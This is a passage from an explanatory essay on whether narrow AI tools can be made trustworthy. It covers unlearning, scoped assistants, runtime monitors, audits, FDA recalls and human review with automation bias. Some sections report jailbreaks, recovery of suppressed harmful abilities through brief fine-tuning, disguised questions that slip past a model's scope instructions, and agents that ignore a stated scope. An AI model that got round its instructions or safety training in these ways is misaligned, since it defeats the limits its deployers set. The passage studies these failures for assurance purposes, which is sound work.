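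Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the harder task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. When they added the simple tasks to the training data, 27 of 40 networks learned the harder one, usually within 200 million examples. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster and more reliably than networks with one, which fits the idea that they solve the simple tasks first and then combine the answers.

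The researchers call the task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in practice. They note that developers can train a self-driving car without a broad collection of text. KataGo also became superhuman by playing only Go. The researchers' experiment shows that some narrow skills may depend on broader training, but developers can't use it to determine which ones.

### Cutting a general model down

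If a tool needs broad training, its developers could train a general model and then remove the abilities they don't want. This would be simple if each ability occupied its own part of the network. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had learned two separate harder tasks. They removed the neurons that contributed least to one task, then briefly retrained the network on that task to repair the damage. They could often still recover some of the network's skill at the other task. The overlap between the two skills varied with the network's random starting weights.

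A modified form of training worked better. They trained the network on the wanted task while adding a penalty to its usual error:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

Each group *g* contains the weights *θ* attached to one neuron. With the penalty, training tends to shrink whole groups to zero, which removes neurons that the wanted task doesn't need. After this training, the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted skill in the example they tested.

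Michaud and colleagues then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, into a specialist in Python code. Removing parts of it and retraining the rest took less data than training a specialist of the same size from scratch. But after some further training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They did not test what else the smaller models could do, so the experiment does not establish that these models are narrow.

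Overlap between skills also makes it harder to remove one without damaging others. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports tests on six language models that differed in how separate their knowledge of biology was from their other knowledge. For the same amount of forgetting, two removal methods did about four times as much damage to other knowledge in the most entangled model as in the least entangled one. A third method did only 1.3 times as much.

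Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specified what a model should keep instead of listing what it should forget. They trained general language models on medical questions while also training them to make nearly random predictions on text the models had generated themselves. The combined objective was

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{forget}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{retain}},$$

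where *λ* sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. The models remained useful for medical questions. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, had produced harmful answers 10 to 53 percent of the time in the original models. Afterwards they succeeded at most 0.3 percent of the time.

But when Sasaki and colleagues specialised the same models in the ordinary way, by training them only on the medical data, all four became more likely to answer plainly harmful questions. A hospital could therefore buy a medical specialist that is less safe outside medicine than the general model it came from.

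The forgetting was also incomplete. The largest model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 71 percent to 0.4 percent, but its score on easy four-choice science questions fell only from 76 percent to 48 percent, when guessing would score 25 percent. Many of the general questions that the models still answered were about subjects close to medicine, such as health and biology. The suppressed abilities could also be recovered. After further training on just 400 general instructions, a model treated this way gave harmful answers to about 40 percent of attacks.

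Sasaki and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights on the medical data alone, and it scored nearly zero. The medical dataset was probably far too small to teach a model English, whatever the structure of the task, so this score may add little support for Michaud's result, even though the setting is more realistic.

Developers may be able to make unlearning last longer by training a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the altered model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), networks trained this way relearned Korean or arithmetic much more slowly than the models they imitated. Slower relearning would make misuse harder, but it does not prove that an ability has gone.

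Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills or one general method of solving problems. If it is a collection of skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the few they want. If it is one general method, they may struggle to build a narrow tool that matches a general model even at the tool's own task.

### A narrow interface on a general model

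Most companies that want a specialist assistant choose the cheaper option of giving a general model written instructions to stick to one job. Relins and Birks would still classify the result as general AI. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such instructions work by turning each of 20 openly available models into 21 different assistants, such as one for medical scheduling, each with lists of what to answer and refuse.

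The off-topic questions were factual multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Lei and colleagues also disguised them to look relevant to the assistant's job without changing their content. Four of the larger models gave these results in English.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
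| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

These tests show that a model can retain abilities that its instructions forbid it to use. Qwen-3 appeared almost perfectly narrow when questions were asked plainly, but not when they were disguised. Mistral resisted disguises best, but it also refused over a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. Reminding the models of their instructions or of the user's actual question improved the results considerably. The questions were harmless, and newer models may do better, so these figures don't measure the danger of current products.

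Greater skill doesn't necessarily make a model better at respecting its limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents that search for security flaws, first without restrictions and then with a stated scope. Models with very similar skill differed significantly in how well they kept to the scope.

A narrow interface can still limit harm if ordinary code outside the model enforces the limits. Suppose a scheduling program discards any model output that isn't one of five appointment times. A disguised chemistry question then gets no answer, even if the model could answer it. Developers can also measure how often the model picks the right appointment, as they would with a narrow tool. But the general model keeps its other abilities, and they become available again if someone removes the restriction or finds a way around it.

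## Can monitoring after deployment replace a trustworthy envelope?

A hospital that can't say where its scan reader fails might still use the tool safely if it could catch failures as they happened, or soon enough to limit the harm. A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs alongside the tool, can examine each input or output and raise an alarm or switch the tool off before anyone acts on the answer. Checks on inputs are fast, but they can't establish that an answer is wrong. Staff can establish that by comparing the tool's answers with the truth once they learn it, but this often happens late, perhaps months later. Users can also report incidents to the maker or a regulator, if they notice the error and decide to report it.

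### An envelope monitor in flight

The simplest runtime monitor checks whether a tool is still within its stated envelope. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe one they built and tested at the German Aerospace Center. The monitored tool was a neural network that detects people in images from a downward-facing camera, so that a future air taxi won't land on anyone. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi, and mannequins for the people.

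The team based the envelope on the network's training data and their own engineering judgment. The drone had to fly 20 to 50 metres above the ground, at no more than 10 metres per second, over marked parts of one airfield, with its camera within 10 degrees of vertical. Its sensors measured all of these conditions, so the monitor only had to compare each reading with a limit. In October 2022 the team made 12 flights and deliberately broke the limits in several, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand, out of 6,993.

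| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images within the envelope | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Precision is the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins it found. Rejecting images from outside the envelope clearly improved both. The size of the improvement depends partly on how often the team broke the limits, so it doesn't show how much the monitor would help in ordinary service.

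More important for safety, the network still missed 13 percent of the mannequins within the envelope. The monitor could not warn of these misses because every condition it measured was within limits. Some of the misses may matter less than they seem to, since a detection counted only if its box closely matched the one drawn by hand. Torens and colleagues also suggest that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and examine the scene several times. If each look had an independent 13 percent chance of missing a person, three looks would all miss that person only 0.2 percent of the time. But successive images of someone standing still are almost identical, so a network that misses the person once may well do so again.

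The team also tested a check on the images themselves. On the last flight, they put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The blur barely changed the images' brightness, saturation or entropy (which the team used to measure contrast), but greatly reduced the number of visible edges. On a scale from 0 to 1, every blurred image scored 0.01 or less for edges, while every image from the other flights scored at least 0.1. A monitor could therefore detect the tape easily by measuring edges, but would probably miss it by measuring only the other three properties.

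The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights tested which images it could reject but not whether an aircraft would respond safely. A similar monitor would not have helped in Tempe, where Uber's car met every condition in its written envelope.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Engineers can also monitor whether inputs resemble the training data, a practice called out-of-distribution detection. Typical methods measure an input's distance from the training examples or look for signs of uncertainty in the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys these methods and discusses how they could support a safety case.

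Their example is a system that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its stated envelope. A rare European sign is inside the envelope, but the model may not have learned it because few training images included it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the training data covered, because of the settings its developers chose. A detector that compares images with the training data has a reasonable chance of flagging the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but the sign that the model failed to learn will resemble that data.

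Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work as well under black ceilings, but a detector may raise an alarm because the images look different. Too many false alarms can slow a system down and lead its operators to distrust the detector. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat unfamiliar inputs as unsafe and who cite a detector's accuracy as proof of safety. Inputs that look similar to the training data but differ in meaning remain especially hard to detect.

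*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls unfamiliarity a rough proxy for error at best, because models can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. It distinguishes envelope monitors and unfamiliarity monitors from monitors of a model's scope, the inputs on which that model is accurate enough. Scope is another name for the competence region, so a reliable scope monitor would be what a hospital needs.

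*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a way to build such a monitor. Engineers would identify the internal features that a landing system relies on to interpret an image of a runway. In use, the monitor would discard any answer the model gave without those features, even if the image looked valid and the model was confident. This could catch some errors that the other monitors miss. But a model might have all the right features and still combine them wrongly, and the monitor would not catch that error.

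### What a monitor is worth to the scan reader

The invented scan reader described earlier was wrong on 3.5 percent of scans at a hospital where 5 percent of scans fell in its failure region. It made errors on 60 percent of the scans in that region and on 0.5 percent of the others. Suppose the hospital adds a monitor that passes doubtful scans to a person, who always reads them correctly. If the monitor flags a share *d* of the scans in the region and a share *f* of the others, the errors that remain, as a share of all scans, are

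$$E = 0.05\,(1-d)\times 60\% + 0.95\,(1-f)\times 0.5\%.$$

| Monitor | Flagged in the region | Flagged elsewhere | Share of all scans flagged | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| One that detects the region | 90% | 5% | 9% | 0.75% |
| One that does not | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3.3% |

The monitor that detects the region prevents nearly four fifths of the errors, but requires a person to read about one scan in 11. The other monitor also sends people many scans to read, but prevents hardly any errors.

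The hospital would find it hard to tell which monitor it had bought, because both flag 5 percent of ordinary scans and would look the same in a test with no scans from the failure region. Measuring the 90 percent figure would take many scans from that region, and a hospital that could collect them would already know enough to exclude the region from the envelope. A monitor is still worth having because it may catch failures that nobody anticipated, especially if they come from an unusual machine whose images look different. But a safety case can't include the claim that it catches 90 percent of failures in a region that nobody has sampled.

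A UK trial had a similar limitation. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran old chest X-rays from two NHS trusts through two commercial AI tools and a monitoring system. At one trust the system flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and most of these had something visibly odd about them, such as poor positioning or an implant. The count of 78 means little, because the researchers' threshold would have flagged slightly under a tenth of the X-rays whatever their quality. The researchers also had no correct diagnoses to compare with the AI tools' answers, so they couldn't tell whether the tools made more mistakes on the flagged X-rays. The other trust's results are missing because the system kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the researchers didn't extract it in time.

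### What Mayo Clinic's alerts caught

Monitoring has a longer record at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinic's experience with 17 radiology algorithms it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Many of them outline organs or other structures in scans. The clinic began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Software emails IT staff when a program crashes or uses too much memory, and staff review each algorithm's use every week. Other alerts flag scans that come from a new model of scanner or have settings outside the usual range.

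The clinic learned from the weekly counts that two algorithms had stopped running. One, which maps nerve fibres, stopped because someone had changed the text description attached to the scans, so the clinic's software no longer sent them to it. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped because a change to the clinic's computer systems had cut off its images. Staff retired it after learning that a similar model was already in use. Before this monitoring, the clinic often found out about missing results from the radiologists waiting for them.

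A third problem took longer to solve. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing to produce output. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which increased the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44. Each failure seemed unique when staff investigated it separately. At the annual review they compared all the failures and found that many involved a new type of CT scanner, whose images were often too large or too finely sliced for the program. They stopped sending it images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than half a millimetre. Monitoring had helped them redraw the envelope along a boundary they could describe and enforce, but only because the software recorded every failure.

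The software keeps no such record when a program finishes normally but outlines the wrong part of the image. It counts the run as a technical success, and the clinic relies on people to notice and report the mistake. For three algorithms, the clinic also saves the outlines after specialists correct them, which lets engineers measure the errors and look for patterns. This works only where someone already checks and redraws the output. For nine of the 17 algorithms, staff review the results but the clinic keeps no formal record of whether they accepted them. Cook and colleagues describe no problem that was found through an automatic alert about a wrong but complete output.

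### How long the truth takes

Tracking a tool's error rate avoids guessing which inputs will cause trouble. But *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, considers this approach better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring, because someone has to supply the correct answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that in medicine those answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

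Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained them or changed their settings during the study, yet none consistently performed as it had in validation. Often the first sign of decline was that predicted risks no longer matched how often the events happened, even though the systems still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. Delays in recording outcomes held up direct checks on performance. Missing input data and slow data transfers gave earlier warning and were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients were.

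That is encouraging, because missing data is easy to monitor. But Kopanitsa observed these associations in only four systems, and they may not hold elsewhere. A scan from the failure region could also arrive on time with nothing missing.

A hospital can find out sooner whether the tool is right by paying experts to check a random sample of its work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for tools that report on normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check quality by looking for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, but they can't do that if no radiologist reads the image.

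If the hospital audits a share *a* of all cases, the probability that the audit has included none of the first *k* errors is $(1-a)^k$. This falls to 5 percent when *k* is about 3/*a*, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. If the hospital audits 1 percent of cases, about 300 errors will occur before it has a 95 percent chance of finding one. At an error rate of 3.5 percent, that takes about 8,600 scans, or 12 weeks for a hospital that reads 100 a day. The number of errors doesn't depend on the tool's accuracy, though a more accurate tool would take longer to make them.

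If the experts need *D* days to learn the right answer, and the tool makes *r* errors a day, the total grows to about

$$K = \frac{3}{a} + rD.$$

With a delay of 90 days, the hospital would have to expect more than 600 errors before it learned of the first.

One audited error wouldn't prove anything was wrong, either. The scan reader had an error rate of 0.56 percent in testing, so the hospital expects an occasional mistake. To distinguish that rate from 3.5 percent, the hospital could audit 225 scans and investigate if it found four or more errors. It would find that many about 95 percent of the time at the higher rate and 4 percent of the time at the lower one. But if it audited 1 percent of scans, the tool would have read 22,500 by then and, at the higher rate, made about 780 errors. These figures also assume that auditors recognise every error they see, but people often miss some.

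Auditing 10 percent of scans would cut the 300 errors to 30, at ten times the cost. A good input monitor would be cheaper, because the hospital could audit the flagged scans first. With the better monitor in the table above, the tool would be wrong on about 29 percent of flagged scans, so checking ten of them would probably reveal the problem. The hospital wouldn't need to know in advance how good the monitor was. If the flagged scans contained no more errors than the rest, it would learn that the monitor was not much use.

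Many hospitals do not continuously monitor their AI tools. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1 percent of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for changes in the data or performance. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not settled on a monitoring method and was still asking the public which measures to track and what should trigger a closer look, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

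### Incident reports and recalls

Makers of medical devices in the US must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on a set of 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of them. Most of the reports were about a machine that identifies microbes or a blood-glucose monitor that works with an app.

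These two products aren't necessarily worse than the rest. Their makers may report problems more diligently, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. For the same reasons, a lack of reports about the other devices is not good evidence that they are safe.

The reporting system is also better suited to broken equipment than to models that make errors. Makers classified 91 percent of the reports as malfunctions, but a model that performs badly on one group of patients may be running exactly as its makers built it. None of the reports included where the event happened, so researchers can't use them to find tools that fail at particular hospitals. People also can't report an error until they notice it. When a scan-reading tool misses a tumour, its output is the same as when there is no tumour, and the patient may not learn of the mistake for years.

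Recalls show how long it can take before a maker acts on a problem. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tracked 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 percent. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days. These times leave out any faults still undiscovered at the end of the study. They also don't show how long each fault had existed, since a later update could have introduced it. Some recalls may not have involved model errors, because 29 of the 43 devices combined software with hardware.

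Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports on the 43 recalled devices, and found none for 22 of them. They searched by device and maker name, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, someone relying on these public sources would probably have had no warning about many of the devices before the recalls.

Ren and colleagues also looked for features that predict recalls. They expressed the results as hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means recalls happen at twice the rate. The last column gives the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true ratio under their statistical model.

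| Feature of the device | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combines software with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Has reported problems with how people use it | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Lacks information on whether makers did a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

Such wide intervals are unsurprising with only 43 recalls and more than 30 possible predictors. The study counts missing information about clinical studies as a risk factor, but the interval for that factor also includes no effect and a slightly lower risk. A hospital could not use these ratios to decide which tools to trust.

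*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found clearer evidence that clinical testing matters. It counted recalls differently and linked 182 of them to 60 of 950 devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, so people do sometimes discover wrong outputs and respond to them. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, but 108 of the 182 were still unresolved when the study ended.

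### Errors that people can afford to learn from

Checks on outcomes and incident reports reveal a failure only after it has happened, so they can replace a trustworthy envelope only when people can tolerate the failures that happen first. This is most likely when errors are frequent enough to show a pattern, people can reverse their effects, and the correct answer becomes known quickly.

A film recommender meets all these conditions. Viewers abandon a bad suggestion within minutes, and the company can record every case, so it learns of the first error almost at once. That error wastes a few minutes of one viewer's time. The company can use the recommender without knowing its competence region and improve it from the complaints.

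Weather forecasts also get quick and complete feedback, but the most important failures are rare. Researchers comparing AI and physics-based forecasts found only 28 cases of heat far beyond the old record in a year. A forecaster might wait several years for more cases, and nobody can reverse the deaths in a heatwave that the model missed.

The scan reader makes errors often enough for the hospital to count them, but an error can deprive a patient of months of treatment and may take that long to discover. Monitoring could still show the hospital which machine was causing trouble, as it did at Mayo, and prevent later errors. A monitor that recognised every error immediately afterwards would still be too late for the aircraft controller, whose worst output could kill 150 people. An input monitor could help by handing control to a simpler system in time, but before the first flight its designers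 would need evidence that it recognised the dangerous inputs.

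## Can human review catch the errors?

Many organisations have a person check a tool's answer before anyone acts on it, which could prevent harm that an audit or incident report would reveal only afterwards. But this review can replace a trustworthy description of the tool's competence region only if reviewers notice errors without being warned which inputs are likely to cause them.

The invented scan reader was wrong on 3.5 percent of scans at the hospital with the unusual machine. A reviewer who caught 90 percent of the errors would cut that rate to 0.35 percent. A reviewer who caught 40 percent, perhaps because the tool gave plausible answers with high confidence, would cut it to 2.1 percent.

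Reviewers can also overturn correct answers. If the tool has error rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct answers, the final error rate is

$$E = e(1-c) + (1-e)w.$$

If *w* is 2 percent, the weaker reviewer ends up with an error rate of about 4 percent, which is higher than the tool's rate without review. Even the stronger reviewer ends up at 2.3 percent.

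### Experts who received wrong advice

Researchers can estimate how many errors expert reviewers catch by knowingly giving them wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 US clinicians on written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each disease had a standard treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored the likelihood of each disease, and the researchers drew three of the six cases from a set where they had found its predictions to be bad.

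The main analysis covered only the treatment decisions linked to those predictions, and about 89 percent of the predictions were wrong. Clinicians made the right decision 62 percent of the time without AI, but only 50 percent when they saw the predictions. Each decision was whether to give a treatment, so they must have overruled roughly half of the wrong predictions. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the drop, although the survey took only about 20 minutes. For another group, the tool withheld the bad predictions and told clinicians to decide for themselves, and they were right 55 percent of the time.

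People trained to evaluate AI critically may still fail to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors given error-free recommendations.

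The scores seem to cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with wrong advice was probably larger than the overall gap suggests. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of correct help rather than errors making the doctors worse than they would have been alone. The US study is better evidence that wrong advice does harm, because it measured a baseline without AI.

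A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
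|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists followed the false suggestions, or made some other mistake, more than half the time.

Real tools produce similar behaviour. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI's answer differed from the reference answer in 12 percent of cases. Readers followed it in 70 percent of the cases where it missed a problem and in about three quarters of its false alarms. Yet its help raised their score from 69 to 90 percent on a measure of how well they told normal from abnormal findings, where guessing scores 50. A tool can therefore make its users much more accurate even though they accept most of its errors.

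These experiments may exaggerate the problem because nobody's health was at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with little reason to check the advice carefully. But Dratsch's radiologists followed bad suggestions even on a familiar task. Experiments could also understate the problem, since they contain far more errors than a reviewer would normally see. Someone who expects an error in one case out of 30 may become less watchful, like the distracted driver in Tempe.

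### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Before adding a reviewer, a hospital would want to know whether the person and the tool together make fewer errors than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different measures, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, this is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation:

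$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), released in October 2026, updates their earlier analysis, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Comparison | *g*, 2024 analysis | *g*, 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
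| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The 2024 result is more relevant to narrow tools, because the update includes only experiments with generative AI, but it is also less stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The update's figure of −0.35 comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and only small samples of the agents' work were checked.

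The averages hide a large difference between tasks. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both partners when the person was the better one (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
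| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Reviewers would be most useful on inputs unlike the training data, where a tool is more likely to fail. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with AI did no better on such inputs than the AI alone, across three difficult tasks.

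### Why superhuman tools are harder to review

The fewer errors a tool makes, the less reason its reviewer has to overrule it. Suppose a doctor reads every scan before seeing a scan-reading tool's answer, and is wrong on 5 percent of scans of every kind, with errors unrelated to the tool's. The tool can only flag a scan or leave it unflagged, so whenever the two disagree, exactly one is right.

| Scans | Tool's error rate | Share on which they disagree | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
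|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| In the failure region | 60% | 59% | 97% |
| All scans at the hospital | 3.5% | 8.1% | 41% |

A doctor who doesn't know about the failure region can use only the last row. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, this doctor makes the fewest mistakes by accepting the tool's answer every time, which catches none of its errors. To catch them, the doctor needs to know which scans are in the region, which is the knowledge that review was supposed to replace. With it, the doctor can overrule the tool on those scans and accept its answer on the rest, cutting the error rate to 0.7 percent.

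Deferring to a good tool can therefore be reasonable rather than lazy or biased. Bengio and colleagues list the belief that a system's judgement is better than one's own as one cause of automation bias, but for many tools that belief is usually correct.

Superhuman tools are also harder to review, because their best answers can look like mistakes. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that several commentators at first thought was an error. It turned out to be one of the strongest moves of the game, but a human reviewer with a veto might well have blocked it.

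KataGo's ring failures show the opposite problem. A professional reviewing its moves might see that its stones were in danger. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning would still be high, and it would have been right in nearly every earlier disagreement, so the professional would need some reason to think this position was different.

### Where review works

Review is much more reliable when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them. The reviewer doesn't need to know where the tool is competent, because the check works equally well on every input. A chemist can reject a predicted protein structure if two atoms occupy the same space, though a structure that passes this test may still be wrong. Mayo Clinic's specialists can compare an organ's outline with the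 scan underneath.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its answers become harder to verify. It also finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update people gained more from AI that explained its answers. They could have gained by accepting more of the correct answers, even if the explanations did not help them spot errors.

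Reviewers may also resist wrong advice better if they commit to a judgement before seeing the advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, received feedback from an AI and could then change their minds. Incorrect feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. The effect was far smaller than in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks differed too much to attribute this only to participants judging first.

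*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used the same order with pathology experts, who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched sides to agree with it 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. The 38 harmful switches were 7 percent of all assessments, but in many assessments the AI was correct or agreed with the expert, so 7 percent is not the rate at which wrong advice misled the experts. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

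An independent first judgement is most useful if the hospital has some way to settle disagreements. In the scan-reader example, the doctor and the tool disagree on 8.1 percent of scans. If the hospital sent all of these for a further test that was always right, the only remaining errors would be on the 0.17 percent of scans that both got wrong. The hospital wouldn't need to know where the failure region was, but a doctor would have to read every scan, so the tool would save no reading time. The 0.17 percent figure assumes that the doctor and the tool tend to err on different scans. If an unusual machine produced blurred images that misled both, more errors would remain.

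Breast screening in many countries already works in a similar way, with two radiologists reading each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI saved work by replacing the second radiologist. This halved the independent readings by radiologists without reducing the number of cancers found, but sent 38 percent more cases to arbitration.

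The same paper tested what happens when the second reader sees the first opinion. When that opinion was wrong, readers had about twice the odds of correcting it if it came from an AI rather than a colleague, so they did not defer more to the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8 percent against 85.0 percent with a colleague, because the AI raised more false alarms.

Independent answers can also be combined without anyone reviewing them. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers pooled over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models had made of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI because the two made different kinds of error. Splitting a task between people and AI may help for a similar reason. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues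 found that this was associated with better results, but this was not a controlled test.

### Reviewers who lose practice

Even where review works at first, reviewers may get worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during some examinations. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

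The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found growths without AI, not how well they caught its errors. But a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided will probably also notice fewer of those the AI misses.

A modest loss of skill can have a large effect when review is the main safeguard. If the scan reader's reviewer went from catching 90 percent of its errors to 80 percent, the number that reached patients would double. A hospital that had tested its reviewers only when it introduced the tool would not know this had happened. Trainees could be a bigger problem, because someone who has always worked with the tool may never acquire the skill. The hospital could have staff read some scans without AI, which would keep them in practice and show whether they were getting worse. This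 would take up some of the time the tool saves.

### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

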